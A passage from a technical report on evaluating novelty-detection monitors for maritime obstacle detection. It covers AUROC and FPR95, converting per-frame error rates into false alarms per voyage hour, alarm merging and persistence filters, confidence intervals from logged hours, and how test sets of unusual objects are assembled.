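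The weakest assumption is that ordinary scores follow a normal distribution. A calibration set of 1,000 frames will probably contain no scores above a threshold of 4.23 standard deviations, and real footage may well have more scores that extreme than a normal distribution would. Suppose that one ordinary frame in 1,000 contains glare and scores just like a novel frame. AUROC falls only from 0.98 to 0.9795, but at one flagged frame a day, recall can't exceed about 1.2%, because any threshold that caught more novel frames would also flag too many frames of glare.

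These recalls are per frame, so the miss rate per encounter can be well below 91%, depending on how similar the scores of successive frames are.

### Two monitors with the same AUROC

Suppose we drop the assumption of equal spread and compare two invented monitors whose ordinary scores both have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Monitor A's novel scores have a mean of 4.59 and a standard deviation of 2, so some objects score extremely high and others hardly stand out. Monitor B's have a mean of 2.30 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so nearly all objects look mildly unusual. AUROC is $\Phi(\mu/\sqrt{1+\sigma^2})$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the novel scores, and it is 0.98 for both monitors.

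| False positive rate | Flagged ordinary frames at one frame per second | Recall per frame, monitor A | Recall per frame, monitor B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 360 an hour | 95% | 98% |
| 1% | 36 an hour | 87% | 48% |
| 0.1% | 3.6 an hour | 77% | 6% |
| 1/86,400 | 1 a day | 57% | 0.005% |

On a plot, A's curve follows the left edge to more than half the height before it visibly bends away, then climbs slowly. B's curve leaves the left edge almost at once but rises steeply, overtakes A's before the false-alarm rate reaches 10%, and gets close to the top sooner. The areas under the two curves are equal because B gains as much area to the right of the crossing as it loses to the left.

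A ship can only use the extreme left of this plot. The strip from the left edge to a rate of one flagged frame a day contributes at most 0.0000116 to the area, so a monitor that detects no novelty at such low rates can still have an excellent AUROC.

FPR95 is better (lower) for B, at 7.0%, than for A, at 9.6%, even though B is useless at one flagged frame a day. The other version of FPR95, which sets the threshold on ordinary data, happens to give the same two numbers swapped, so A scores better. A also has the higher partial AUROC up to 0.1, at roughly 0.9 to B's 0.8, but this difference understates the enormous gap between them at the rate the ship needs.

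### Thresholds set with unknown objects

A more practical defect of FPR95 is that an operator can't reproduce its threshold. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) describes the calculation as finding the highest threshold that still catches 95% of the anomalous examples, then counting the ordinary examples above it. This requires the scores of unknown objects that the ship has yet to meet. The operator's threshold has to come from ordinary footage, as it did in the monitor that Christensen and colleagues tested, so the operator can't choose the recall in advance. An FPR95 of 10% means that some threshold caught 95% of the anomalies in one particular test set with a 10% false-alarm rate. It doesn't help the operator find the threshold that will catch 95% of the containers and logs on the route.

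Benchmarks make this worse by using a new threshold for each set of novel images. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues object that a system in use has only one. They fixed a single threshold for ODIN, a method that scores novelty from a classifier's confidence, so that it flagged 5% of ordinary photographs. At that threshold, ODIN missed 4% of one novel set, 11% of another and 51% of a third, which consisted of house numbers. A rival method, SNGP, missed 14%, 5% and 5% of the same sets. Both the miss rate and which method is better therefore depend on the novel images used in the test.

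Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) show in *Fi-ImageNet-1k* how much the choice of novel images can change the result. They tested 21 ways of scoring novelty on 15 sets of novel images, using the same image classifier and the same collection of ordinary photographs throughout. Their version of FPR95 is the share of novel images accepted when 95% of ordinary ones are accepted. Even with the best scoring method for each set, this share ranged from 1.2% on a set of plants to 65% on their own set.

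Their set consists of 655 mislabelled images from the standard collection of ordinary photographs. Annotators agreed that each showed something outside the 1,000 known classes, such as a species of fish labelled as an electric ray. These images are hard partly because they closely resemble known classes. They also come from the same source as the ordinary ones, so photographic style doesn't help a monitor tell them apart. Sampling error explains little of the gap, since with 655 images the 95% margin is less than four percentage points either way. The hardest set by FPR95 was not the hardest by AUROC. The monitors accepted far more images from the new set than from an older one, but AUROC was slightly higher on the new set, at 84.2% compared with 83.3%.

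One remedy is to fix the false positive rate and report the recall, instead of the reverse. *DCV-ROOD Evaluation Framework* (2025) does this at a false positive rate of 5%. The threshold then comes from ordinary data, as it would on a ship, and novel examples are used only to measure recall. A maritime test could use the same method with a far lower false positive rate.

### Benchmarks for object detectors

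When a monitor scores a detector's boxes one by one, the benchmark can also mislabel known objects as novel. The usual benchmark trains a detector on one collection of images, then runs it on another that should contain none of the known classes. Every box in the second collection counts as novel, whatever it surrounds. Montoya and colleagues inspected these images and found known classes in them, including people or parts of people in 106 images and dining tables in 142. A monitor that correctly treats a person as familiar therefore gets a lower score. *In or Out?* (2023) had found the same fault in benchmarks for image classifiers, where the better detectors often recognized the known objects and the benchmarks counted this as a mistake.

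Objects that the detector never boxes are a bigger problem for ships. They have no score, so AUROC and FPR95 can't count them. In the benchmark set where 59% of the images had no boxes, the published AUROC described only the remaining 41%. Montoya and colleagues therefore add the recall of unknown objects, which is the share of labelled unknown objects that the system locates and marks as unknown. On the sets least like the training data, one scoring method reached an AUROC of 97% to 98% with one of the detectors, but methods of its kind found only about 9% of the unknown objects on average, and several other kinds found about 3%. This recall depends on complete labels, so it doesn't count a correctly found unknown object that the annotators overlooked.

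The false positive rate can also vary widely between kinds of object, even when the overall rate is acceptable. Lee and colleagues set one threshold to flag about 5% of the known objects in driving scenes, then grouped the objects' bounding boxes by size and by whether they touched the edge of the image. The false positive rate ranged from 0% to 36.6% across the groups. If a maritime detector behaves similarly, a monitor with an acceptable overall rate might flag a third of small, distant boats. Lee and colleagues narrowed the range to 2.6% to 5.8%, mainly by comparing each box only with known objects from the same group.

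The same mixing can lower AUROC. In an invented example, small boxes score much higher than large ones, whether or not the object is known. Within each size, the scores separate novel objects from known ones with an AUROC of 0.92, but pooling the sizes lowers it to 0.71. A poor AUROC may therefore mean that the scores need adjusting for size rather than that they contain no information.

Lee and colleagues also checked whether their monitor reacted to the objects at all. They scored boxes placed on empty background in both the ordinary and the novel images. If the monitor reacts only to objects, the AUROC for these boxes should be 50%. It was within six points of that in three of the four pairings of image collections, but 73.5% in the fourth. Part of the benchmark score in that pairing probably came from differences between the collections. A test at sea would risk the same error if it took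 its ordinary images from the ship's own camera and its images of containers from the internet.

### Rashidi's audit of surveillance cameras

The tests above mostly change the novel images and keep the ordinary ones. Rashidi (2026), in *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability*, also changed the ordinary scene. His monitors resemble the one Christensen and colleagues tried on maritime images, but they use a pretrained network, the feature extractor, to turn each image directly into a vector. They then score the image by its average similarity to the five closest stored vectors instead of only the closest.

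Rashidi used four feature extractors and four surveillance datasets of pedestrian walkways and campuses, where the anomalies include bicycles, carts and people running. With each extractor, he built a record of normal footage from each dataset and tested it on all four, which made 64 combinations. The mean AUROC was 0.704 when the training and test footage came from the same dataset, and 0.499, no better than guessing, when they came from different ones. DINOv2 had the highest average of the four extractors on the same dataset and the lowest on different ones. Rashidi also tried a second method of measuring distance from the normal footage on three of the datasets and got almost the same results.

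He also converted the results into false alarms per hour. At 10 frames per second, with the threshold set to catch 90% of anomalous frames, the median across all 64 combinations was 31,931. An hour of ordinary footage contains 36,000 frames, so this is about 89% of them. A monitor that flagged 90% of frames at random would catch the same share of anomalies and raise 32,400 false alarms an hour. The near-chance median is unsurprising, because three quarters of the combinations test a monitor on an unfamiliar scene.

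The median for familiar scenes, 26,406 an hour, is more useful for judging how informative an AUROC is. The model with two normal distributions comes close here, predicting about 25,200 an hour for an AUROC of 0.704. The model is much harder to check at the very low false positive rates that a ship needs.

Rashidi's figures count flagged frames, not merged alarms, so 31,931 is not the number of times an alarm would sound. If a monitor flags nearly nine frames in ten, merging them would produce a few alarms that hardly ever stop, which would be just as useless to the crew. The figures also depend on the choice of 90% recall, since a higher threshold would flag fewer frames and miss more anomalies.

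The percentages also do not carry over to ships. The cameras were fixed and on land, so each monitor could learn one background in detail and then fail when the background changed. A ship's camera sees a changing background from the start, which might make its monitor more tolerant of new scenes. But a ship also sails into harbours and weather that are missing from the monitor's record of ordinary scenes, and the monitor could fail there in the same way. Rashidi did not test methods that use motion or networks trained specifically for the task, and he says either might change the numbers.

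### Where AUROC is useful

AUROC is still a reasonable measure for developers, who may need to compare five candidate scores early in a project, before they know how many false alarms the crew will accept. *Low-Power, Neuromorphic, Acoustic Anomaly Detection for Persistent Machine Monitoring* (2026) defends AUROC on these grounds, because the threshold depends on the cost of false alarms and no labelled anomalies are available in training. Developers can also estimate AUROC roughly from 100 ordinary frames and ten novel ones, whereas those 100 frames contain almost no information about a false positive rate of 1 in 86,400.

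The system with the best AUROC often also scores best on other measures. *AnomalyClaw* (2026) compared a system for finding visual anomalies with a baseline in 12 fields, from shop goods to roads. The precision-recall area closely followed AUROC, and the system's FPR95 was lower than the baseline's in every field except brain scans. There, the system had a better AUROC than the baseline, but its FPR95 was three percentage points higher.

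Humblot-Renaux and colleagues propose a measure called the area under the threshold curve (AUTC). They rescale the scores to run from 0 to 1, plot the false positive rate and the miss rate against the threshold, and average the areas under the two curves. Lower values are better, and a monitor gets a low value when its ordinary scores lie near 0 and its novel scores near 1, so that a slightly wrong threshold causes few extra errors. AUROC does not reflect the size of this gap, because it is perfect whenever the two groups of scores do not overlap.

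But AUTC also averages over thresholds that no ship would use, and rescaling the scores can change it without changing which frames the monitor could separate. In the researchers' own results, AUTC was misleading on one set of novel images. It favoured SNGP over ODIN, 26 to 34 (lower is better), but at the threshold that flagged 5% of ordinary images, SNGP missed 14% of the novel ones and ODIN missed 4%. The researchers advise reporting error rates at a fixed threshold alongside AUTC, using the same threshold for every novel set.

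A developer choosing a monitor for a ship could use AUROC to discard the weakest scores, then compare the rest by recall at the false positive rate the crew can tolerate. Monitors A and B would both pass the first step, and the second would distinguish them if the developer had collected enough ordinary footage to set the threshold.

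## From frame errors to false alarms per voyage hour

Converting a false positive rate per frame into false alarms per hour begins with a multiplication. On ordinary water, a monitor that scores $r$ frames per second with a false positive rate of $F$ produces

$$\text{flagged frames per hour} = 3600 \times r \times F$$

The monitor that Christensen and colleagues tested processed 0.5 to 1 frame per second with a false positive rate of about 4%, so it would flag 72 to 144 ordinary frames an hour. That range reflects only the variation in frame rate. The false positive rate is also uncertain, because it comes from about four flags in 100 frames, which is consistent with a true rate of roughly 1% to 10%. The monitor could therefore flag anywhere from about 20 to 360 ordinary frames an hour.

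The threshold gives a second estimate, because it is set to flag about 5% of similar frames, or 90 to 180 an hour. Bridges, Jamieson and Reed (2017), in *Setting the threshold for high throughput detectors*, prove a general version of this for alerts on computer networks. If the threshold flags observations that have a probability of at most $\beta$ under the model of ordinary data, then $n$ observations should produce at most $\beta n$ alerts on average. The bound fails when the data no longer match the model, and they use such failures as a warning that the model needs refitting. If a ship's monitor should flag 180 frames an hour but flags 600 for days in a new harbour, its stored scenes don't represent that harbour.

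Recent work on robots suggests that such failures are common. In *RESCUE* (2026), a monitor set for 5% false alarms on validation data produced 26.5% in use, although it still ranked failures well. The monitor in *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) adjusts its threshold as it works. It raised false alarms in 8% to 9% of successful attempts at a task, close to its target, but in 19% to 37% when several conditions drifted together.

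Adjusting the threshold can also cause missed failures. That monitor learns only from successful attempts. When it learned from every attempt instead, false alarms fell to 0.5%, but the share of failures it caught fell from 94% to 29%. A ship's monitor that treated all recent footage as ordinary could likewise adapt to debris and fail to report it.

### How flagged frames become alarms

Nobody can respond to 144 notifications an hour, so the software combines flagged frames before it notifies anyone. The simplest method merges consecutive flags that are less than a set time apart. Suppose a monitor flags frames at 0, 4, 9, 50, 55 and 300 seconds. A limit of 10 seconds gives three alarms, one minute gives two, and five minutes gives one.

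A long gap can make a bad monitor look good. If 4% of frames were flagged at random, at one frame per second, a 10-second gap would give about 96 alarms an hour and a one-minute gap about 12. A five-minute gap would give fewer than one alarm per 1,000 hours, because the first alarm would stay on for about two months.

Developers of seizure monitors, which alert carers to epileptic fits, face the same problem and publish their merging rules. *Intra- and Inter-Subject Perspectives on the Detection of Focal Onset Motor Seizures* fills gaps of up to 30 seconds between flags and discards isolated ones. *Weak self-supervised learning for seizure forecasting* counts all wrong alarms within the same hour as one, so even a system that raised false alarms constantly would score no more than 24 a day. It also calculates how much time patients spend under a warning, which would expose such a system.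 A ship's false-alarm rate needs to be reported with both the merging rule and the share of time the alarm is on.

If the monitor scores individual boxes, the software can also track each object from frame to frame and raise one alarm per object. A whole-frame monitor gives no positions to track, so the software can only merge flagged frames that are close in time. If glare has already set off the alarm when a container comes into view, the container gets no separate alarm.

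A persistence filter raises an alarm only after several flagged frames in a row. *Hybrid Spike-Encoded Spiking Neural Networks for Real-Time EEG Seizure Detection*, for example, requires ten. For a filter that requires three, with a false positive rate of 4% per frame and independent frames, the chance of three false flags in a row is 0.04³, or 0.000064. At 3,600 frames an hour, that gives about 0.2 false alarms an hour, or one every four to five hours.

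Cubing the false positive rate lowers it but also magnifies the uncertainty about it. Three false positives in a row would occur about once in 12 days if the actual rate per frame is 1%, but 3.6 times an hour if it is 10%, and a test of 100 frames can't be used to distinguish these two rates.

### Why successive frames are not independent

The larger problem is the assumption that frame errors are independent. A patch of sun glitter can last for minutes while the ship holds its course, so whatever made the monitor flag one frame is still there in the next. If all 144 flagged frames in an hour come from one patch lasting two minutes and 24 seconds, the filter only delays the alarm by two seconds. If they come from 48 breaking waves that each last three frames, the filter lets through 48 alarms.

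A simple model covers the cases in between. Let $q$ be the chance that the frame after a flagged one is also flagged, and keep the overall share of flagged frames at 4%. The hour then contains $144(1-q)$ separate runs of flagged frames, and a fraction $q^2$ of them last at least three frames.

| Chance $q$ that the next frame is also flagged | Average run, in frames | Runs per hour | Runs of three or more per hour |
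|---|---|---|---|
| 4% (independent frames) | 1.04 | 138 | 0.2 |
| 50% | 2 | 72 | 18 |
| 90% | 10 | 14 | 12 |
| 99% | 100 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

The false positive rate is the same in every row. The filter removes nearly all alarms in the first row and almost none in the last. Runs of a few frames leave the most false alarms after filtering, because they are long enough to pass the filter but short enough that the errors are spread over many separate alarms.

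Formulas for false alarms often assume independence. *Online Anomaly Detection in Surveillance Videos* (2020) defines the false-alarm rate as the inverse of the average time between false alarms, and derives a bound on it by arguing that evidence from ordinary frames is independent over time. *Simulation and Real-World Evaluation of Attack Detection Schemes* (2018), which concerns attacks on control systems, finds that the errors its detectors monitor are correlated, and that assuming otherwise gives consistently wrong false-alarm rates. It instead simulates the system for a long time at many thresholds and tabulates the false-alarm rate at each. The equivalent at sea is to replay recorded voyages, not shuffled test images, through the complete alarm software in time order and count the alarms.

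### What video adds, and what filtering costs

Video can also help the software recognize glitter, because a reflection warps as the water moves, while a real object keeps its shape. *Temporal Context for Robust Maritime Obstacle Detection* (Žust and Kristan, 2022) uses this difference in a network that marks obstacles in the current frame with the help of the five frames before it. On the MODS images, false detections fell from 2,492 to 1,540, and from 629 to 261 within 15 metres of the boat, with practically no loss of true detections. Using only one earlier frame removed 30% of the false detections. The method fails on very calm water, where reflections don't warp.

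These counts convert to hourly rates. Bovcon and colleagues annotated one frame per second, about 8,080 in all, and did not count false detections on the 5% of frames with incomplete labels. The remaining frames cover 2.1 hours, so the improved network made about 720 false detections an hour, 120 of them within 15 metres. Each frame is counted separately, so one reflection may account for dozens of these detections.

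The rate on an ordinary voyage is probably lower, since Bovcon and colleagues chose the clips from 48 hours of footage partly because they showed glitter, foam and debris. But even if the network had made no false detections in the rest of the footage, the average would be 32 an hour. Žust and Kristan say false detections cause "frequent and unnecessary slowdowns" and make such methods impractical.

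*Road Obstacle Video Segmentation* (2025) also reports significantly fewer false positives from video than from single images. In *Adaptive Entropy-Driven Sensor Selection in a Camera-LiDAR Particle Filter for Single-Vessel Tracking* (2026), a second classifier removed 44% of 26,316 candidate boxes, many of them produced by waves, glints and foam. But adding frames does little when the underlying score is weak. *TRIM* (2026) monitors a 3D object detector through its internal activations, and using eight frames instead of one lowered the false-alarm rate at 95% recall only from 83% to 77%.

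Filters also remove some correct detections. The water-reflection filter in *Impact of Surface Reflections in Maritime Obstacle Detection* (2024) cut false positives by 35% and true positives by 1.65%. That trade is good if the system still detects the same boats in other frames, but poor if the filter removes the only detections of a floating log.

A persistence filter also delays the alarm. Waiting for a third flag takes two seconds at one frame per second and four seconds at half that frame rate. A ferry at 10 knots covers 10 metres in two seconds and 21 metres in four. In the earlier example, the ferry under automatic control stopped with 5 metres to spare, so a two-second delay would turn that success into a miss.

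Requiring three flags in a row is most likely to miss objects that appear only briefly. A low log in a swell may show for two seconds on each crest, so at one frame per second it never produces three flags in a row. The requirement can also miss an object that stays in view for ten frames. If the monitor has a 50% chance of flagging each frame, independently of the others, it will almost certainly flag at least one, but the chance of three in a row is only 51%.

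A looser rule, such as any three flags within ten frames, would catch more of these objects. If frames are independent and the false positive rate is 4%, it would also trigger about six false alarms an hour instead of 0.2.

### Estimating the rate from logged hours

Once the alarm software is no longer changing, the estimated false-alarm rate is the number of false alarms divided by the hours at sea. The usual confidence interval assumes that false alarms follow a Poisson process, occurring independently at a constant average rate. The lower limit is the rate that would give a 2.5% chance of at least as many false alarms as were observed, and the upper limit is the rate that would give a 2.5% chance of at most that many.

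Man-overboard detection provides a worked example. According to *MARSS completes ISO 21195 Phase 3 testing for MOBtronic man-overboard detection system*, a press release in COTS Journal, the manufacturer MARSS recorded an average of 0.45 false alarms a day over more than 90 days on a vessel in the Mediterranean, in testing witnessed by an independent classification body. If we take the period as 90 days, this is about 40 alarms, with a Poisson interval of 0.32 to 0.61 a day. The whole interval is below the standard's limit of one a day.

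The conclusion depends on how the alarms were spread over the 90 days. If the 40 alarms came in ten bursts of four, there are only ten independent events, and the interval widens to between 0.21 and 0.82 alarms a day. If they came in four bursts of ten, the upper end of the interval rises to 1.14, and the trial no longer shows that the long-run rate is below the limit. MARSS names ship operations, birds and cleaning as typical causes, which could all easily produce bursts.

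Another manufacturer, Zelim, claims that its system raised less than one false alarm a day during 90 winter days on a cruise ship (*Zelim’s ZOE Becomes First Fully Certified Man-Overboard Detection System*, The Maritime Executive, 2026). Lloyd's Register certified the system, but the press release doesn't include the count of false alarms needed to calculate a confidence interval. Both products look for only one kind of event, so a monitor that responds to anything unfamiliar will probably raise more false alarms.

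When the log contains no false alarms, the Poisson assumption gives the "rule of three". The chance of none in $T$ hours at a rate $\lambda$ is $e^{-\lambda T}$, which falls to 5% when $\lambda T$ is about 3, so the upper 95% limit is $3/T$. If there are no false alarms in 300 hours, the rate is below one per 100 hours at 95% confidence. Similarly, 72 hours without one would give a rate below one per day, but that claim is unjustified if the ship spent those three days in flat calm under an overcast sky.

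The rule of three wrongly treats every hour as an independent trial. Suppose the 300 silent hours consist of ten 30-hour voyages, and false alarms come in bursts of 50 on occasional voyages. After ten voyages without a burst, we still can't rule out, at the 95% level, that about 26% of voyages have one. The true rate could then be 0.43 false alarms an hour, about 40 times the limit from the rule of three.

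Seizure monitors show this kind of clustering. In *Wearable Reduced-Channel EEG System for Remote Seizure Monitoring*, one patient had 99 false detections in 93 hours, or about one an hour, while no other patient had more than 0.17 an hour. *Temporal Divergence of True and False Alarms in Pediatric Nocturnal Seizure Monitoring* found 30% of false alarms in the last three hours of a 14-hour night, when the children were waking up. For a ship, the equivalents would be one route with unusually many false alarms and the hours around sunrise and sunset. The whale trials discussed later also had very uneven counts.

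### Resampling voyages and weighting conditions

A better interval uses the voyage as the unit. For example, suppose ten invented voyages of 20 hours each had 0, 1, 0, 2, 0, 1, 0, 24, 1 and 1 false alarms. The total is 30 in 200 hours, or 0.15 an hour, and the Poisson interval is 0.10 to 0.21 an hour.

To resample whole voyages, a computer draws ten from the list at random, allowing repeats, and calculates the alarm rate for that set. It does this thousands of times and finds the range that contains the middle 95% of the rates. About a third of the sets leave out the voyage with 24 alarms, and others contain it two or three times. The resulting interval is 0.02 to 0.39 alarms an hour, more than three times as wide as the Poisson one.

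Even this interval is too narrow when there are few voyages, because resampling can't produce weather the ship never encountered. If several voyages fall in the same stormy week, the week is a better unit to resample than the voyage.

Uneven counts also make the overall rate depend on test conditions. *Prospective Study of a Multimodal Convulsive Seizure Detection Wearable System* reports a false-alarm rate of 0.83, compared with 0.2 in an earlier study with the same sensors. The researchers suggest that longer recordings and more active children explain the difference. A monitor's false-alarm rate could rise similarly when a ship moves from summer trials to winter service.

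The remedy is to report the rate separately by sea state, light and type of water, and then combine the rates according to how the ship will spend its time:

$$\lambda = \sum_k w_k \frac{x_k}{T_k}$$

Here $x_k$ is the number of false alarms in condition $k$, $T_k$ is the number of hours logged in that condition, and $w_k$ is the share of the ship's year spent in that condition. In this invented example, the trial took place mostly in good weather.

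| Condition | Logged hours | False alarms | Rate per hour | Share of the ship's year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open water, calm, no low sun | 150 | 3 | 0.02 | 50% |
| Open water, rough | 30 | 6 | 0.20 | 25% |
| Open water, calm, low sun | 10 | 5 | 0.50 | 10% |
| Harbour | 10 | 1 | 0.10 | 15% |

Dividing all 15 alarms by all 200 hours gives 0.075 false alarms per hour. The weighted rate is 0.125, which means 625 false alarms over a year of 5,000 hours instead of 375. Low-sun hours make up a tenth of the year but contribute more uncertainty to the total than any other row, so further test hours would be most useful there. If the ship also sails at night but the trial covered only daytime, the table needs a night row with the rate left blank, because omitting the row would imply that nights resemble days.

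Finer categories soon have too little data, and nobody knows in advance which ones matter. *When appearance and motion disagree* (2026), which compares a vessel's camera label with how the vessel moves, calls for data from several seasons and ports to find out how much local calibration its alarms need. *4th Workshop on Maritime Computer Vision (MaCVi)* already splits one contest's results by light, reflections and weather. The reference method had the best overall score but scored below the winning entry at night, in heavy reflections, and in rain and fog. These scores measure how well the methods segment the image and do not convert to false alarms per hour.

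### Who decides that an alarm was false

On a ship, the crew usually judges whether each alarm is false. In the MARSS trial, the system logged and categorized the events, and the crew ruled out false alarms by watching a replay. This works for a person falling past the hull, but a dark shape 300 metres away at dusk is harder to judge, and a busy officer may call it a wave because the ship didn't hit anything.

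In some systems, a person reviews detections before the crew is alerted. WhaleSpotter uses thermal cameras to detect whales near ships, but birds, breaking waves and boats can also trigger detections. People check each detection, and according to Nautilus, the aim is for captains to receive no false alerts. Such a system has two false-alarm rates, one for detections sent to the reviewer and one for alerts sent to the captain, and a supplier could quote either. The review also takes up some of the time the ship has to respond, which matters more for a container 200 metres ahead than for a whale several kilometres away.

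Some alarms can't be confirmed as true or false. *Adaptive Remote Sensing Paradigm for Real-Time Alerting of Convulsive Epileptic Seizures* reports 57 false alarms in 230 days of monitoring, plus 30 alarms that could not be checked, mostly because video was missing. It gives the false-alarm rate as a range, from 0.25 a day if none of the 30 was false to 0.38 if all of them were. A similar range could be calculated from a ship's log by counting none, then all, of the alarms marked "unclear" as false.

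Two reviewers working separately will also disagree. Suppose they judge 100 alarms from 500 hours and agree that 84 were false and 2 were correct, but split on the other 14. The disagreement hardly affects the false-alarm rate, which lies between 0.17 and 0.20 an hour. But precision, the share of alarms caused by a relevant unknown object, could be anywhere from 2% to 16%. A third reviewer is therefore most useful for judging the 14 disputed alarms.

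Written rules for common cases also help. In the thermal-camera contest at the same maritime workshop, one team achieved the largest gain from any single technique by correcting inconsistent labels on wind turbines.

### Why most alarms will be false

Precision will be low even for a good monitor, because relevant unknown objects are so rare. The hypothetical ship spends 5,000 hours a year at sea and has five encounters. If its monitor raises one false alarm per day at sea and detects 90% of encounters, the year brings 208 false alarms and 4.5 correct ones on average:

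$$\text{precision} = \frac{4.5}{4.5 + 208} \approx 2\%$$

Perfect detection would raise precision only from 2.1% to 2.3%. For half the alarms to be correct, the monitor would have to go more than 1,100 hours between false alarms. Sailing where encounters are more frequent would raise precision more than improving the monitor's recall. In a river mouth after a flood, with one encounter every 50 hours, the same monitor would have a precision of 30%.

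A fall detector for older people is a real case with almost the same base rate. *Sensitivity and false alarm rate of a fall sensor* reports 15 falls in 15,500 hours of monitoring, or about one per 1,000 hours. The detector caught 12 of them and raised 0.049 false alarms per hour of use, slightly more than one a day. If that rate applies to all the monitored hours, the detector raised about 760 false alarms, and its precision was 1.6%.

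Whether 2% is acceptable depends on how people respond to an alarm. If the officer looks at a screen for 20 seconds each time, the 208 false alarms take about 70 minutes a year, which is little time for four or five warnings of something the ship might hit. With three-minute encounters, as before, a relevant unknown object is in view only 0.005% of the time, and an alarm raises that chance to 2%, about 400 times as high. The warnings are useful only if the officer still looks after the fiftieth false alarm in a row, and how many false alarms a crew can tolerate is a separate question.

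A low false-alarm rate does not make a monitor useful either. One of the robot monitors in *RESCUE* had a false-alarm rate of only 2.3%, yet the researchers estimated that the losses from acting on its alarms outweighed the gains. At sea, the consequences of acting on an alarm vary enormously. If every alarm stopped the ship instead of calling an officer to the screen, the same monitor would cause 208 needless stops a year, some of them in busy channels with other vessels close behind.

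## How test sets of unusual objects are assembled

Developers can measure a monitor's false-alarm rate on ordinary voyages, but five encounters a year with unusual objects are too few to measure its miss rate. They therefore test monitors on sets of images of unusual objects. To assemble these sets, they leave a known class out of training, borrow images from other fields, edit hazards into real frames, simulate hazards, search old recordings, or photograph real debris. The choice of method matters because a monitor that misses almost nothing in one such test can miss most of the objects in another.

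### Leaving a known class out of training

The easiest method needs no new images. Developers remove one class from the training data, train on the rest, and count how often the monitor flags the missing class. Kitware (2024), a software company, did this with the Singapore Maritime Dataset, a collection of videos filmed from the shore and from ships. The company trained a detector on eight classes and tested it on images with the ninth, buoys. In the example on Kitware's poster, the detector labels a buoy as a vessel, but the buoy gets a high novelty score, so a monitor could have caught the mistake.

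Developers who test a monitor on a type of object withheld from training, such as buoys, have to remove the images that contain it, not just the labels. If unlabelled buoys stay in the training images, the detector learns to treat them as background, and the monitor's record of ordinary scenes may include them.

Ward, Borden and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying novel vessel classes with OOD methods*, tested novelty-detection methods with a vessel classifier on computer-generated overhead images, which avoids the shortage of photographs of rare vessels. They wanted to know how well a classifier copes with rare classes for which little or no training data exists, and were concerned that classifiers often give unfamiliar objects a wrong label with high confidence. They knew of little earlier work that applied novelty detection to ships. The test is weak evidence of how these methods would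 perform with a ship's own camera, which views vessels from the side. Unfamiliar vessels are also among the less dangerous novelties, since mislabelling a vessel does little harm by itself.

In *Cross-Dataset Transfer and Unknown-Class Detection in Imbalanced SAR Ship Classification*, Awais, Reggiannini and colleagues (2026) used satellite radar images of the three ship classes that two datasets share. They left out one class at a time and trained a small classifier on the other two, using features from each of six pretrained networks. One of their novelty scores was the distance from an image's features to the average features of the nearest known class. The table gives this score's AUROC with the best of the six networks in each case.

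| Class left out | FUSARShip (resolution about 1.5 m) | OpenSARShip (resolution about 20 m) |
|---|---|---|
| Cargo ships | 60% | 58% |
| Fishing vessels | 66% | 83% |
| Tankers | 88% | 48% |

Tankers were the easiest class to recognize as novel in one dataset and impossible to tell from known ships in the other. A developer who left out only tankers, and tested only on the sharper images, would have reported 88%. *Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?* (2025) argues that almost no real system can rule out a large overlap between ordinary and novel data, so it suggests a better procedure: drawing the left-out classes at random several times and averaging the results.

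Leaving a class out of training and testing on it as novel can be harder or easier than detecting novel objects at sea. A tanker resembles a cargo ship far more than a log does, so it may be harder to recognize as novel. Developers can only leave out objects that somebody has labelled, and people label what they can see clearly. Developers also need many examples, which rules out most of the objects that a novelty monitor is meant to detect. *OSR-ViT* (2024) comes slightly closer to testing for those objects with a set of overhead images in which all ships labelled "other" count as unknown, though these unknowns are still ships.

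### Borrowing images from other fields

Becktor and colleagues used the SHIPS dataset for their ordinary images. It has about 14,000 labelled examples in the seven classes listed earlier, taken from the researchers' own recordings, the Singapore dataset, online pictures of the Danish fjord where the vessel was to sail, and general photo collections. The novel images came from outside the maritime field, from six collections that researchers often use to test classifiers of everyday photographs. One contains textures, one contains house numbers, and four contain scenes and places. Two of those four are a cropped and a resized version of the same collection.

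The paper reports a 44.2% improvement in FPR95 on SHIPS over a plain Wide ResNet, a standard image classifier with no training in novelty detection. This figure uses the version of FPR95 that sets the threshold so that 95% of ordinary images pass. The share of novel images that also passed fell from 54.7% to 30.6%. With the threshold set to catch 95% of novel images instead, the share of ordinary images flagged fell less, from 48.6% to 39.4%. That is a relative improvement of 19%, although the paper's text gives 20.1%.

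Most of the 44.2% comes from an existing method called VOS, which trains the classifier to separate real examples from artificial outliers. With VOS alone, the share of novel images that passed fell from 54.7% to 32.3%. Becktor and colleagues then ran the network ten times on each image, with a random tenth of its units switched off each time, which lowered the share by another 1.6 percentage points.

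Even the improved classifier flagged 39% of the ships, buoys and people when set to catch 95% of images such as textures and house numbers, which ships do not need warnings about. The survey *Towards Open World Detection* (2025) classes three of the six collections as "far" novelty, meaning their content is very different from the ordinary images. Far novelties are usually easier to recognize, so the classifier could well do worse on logs and containers. One of the collections, Places365, includes harbours among its categories, so some of the "novel" images may have shown ships.

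The choice of ordinary images also affects the results. With the same six novel collections, Becktor and colleagues tried logit normalization, a change to how the classifier learns from its errors. When the ordinary images were small everyday photographs, adding it to VOS cut the share of novel images that passed as ordinary from 24% to 13%. When they came from SHIPS, it raised the share from 32% to 89%. A developer who chose a method by its score on everyday photographs would therefore have picked one of the worst for ships. The researchers suspect the cause is that SHIPS is too small and too dominated by certain vessels, but they did not confirm this.

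### Editing hazards into real frames

Hazards can be edited into real images of the sea. Christensen and colleagues used an image generator, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, to add fires and restricted-area signs to frames from their own vessel, because staging such scenes would have been dangerous or impractical. The ten hazards in their monitor test were also edited in, using frames from the Finnish dataset.

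An older technique is to cut objects out of one photograph and paste them into another. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) makes training examples for road scenes this way, pasting objects at random sizes and positions. At sea, random sizes and positions would make some containers as large as a ferry and put others in the sky. *A Survey on Industrial Anomaly Synthesis* (2025) lists the usual signs of pasting in factory images: visible blending, mismatched edges, and objects that don't belong in the scene.

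Simple geometry can catch the worst errors of size. On calm open water, an object of height $H$ at distance $D$ appears $fH/D$ pixels high, where $f$ is the camera's focal length in pixels. Its waterline lies about $fh/D$ pixels below the horizon, where $h$ is the camera's height above the water. Dividing one by the other gives

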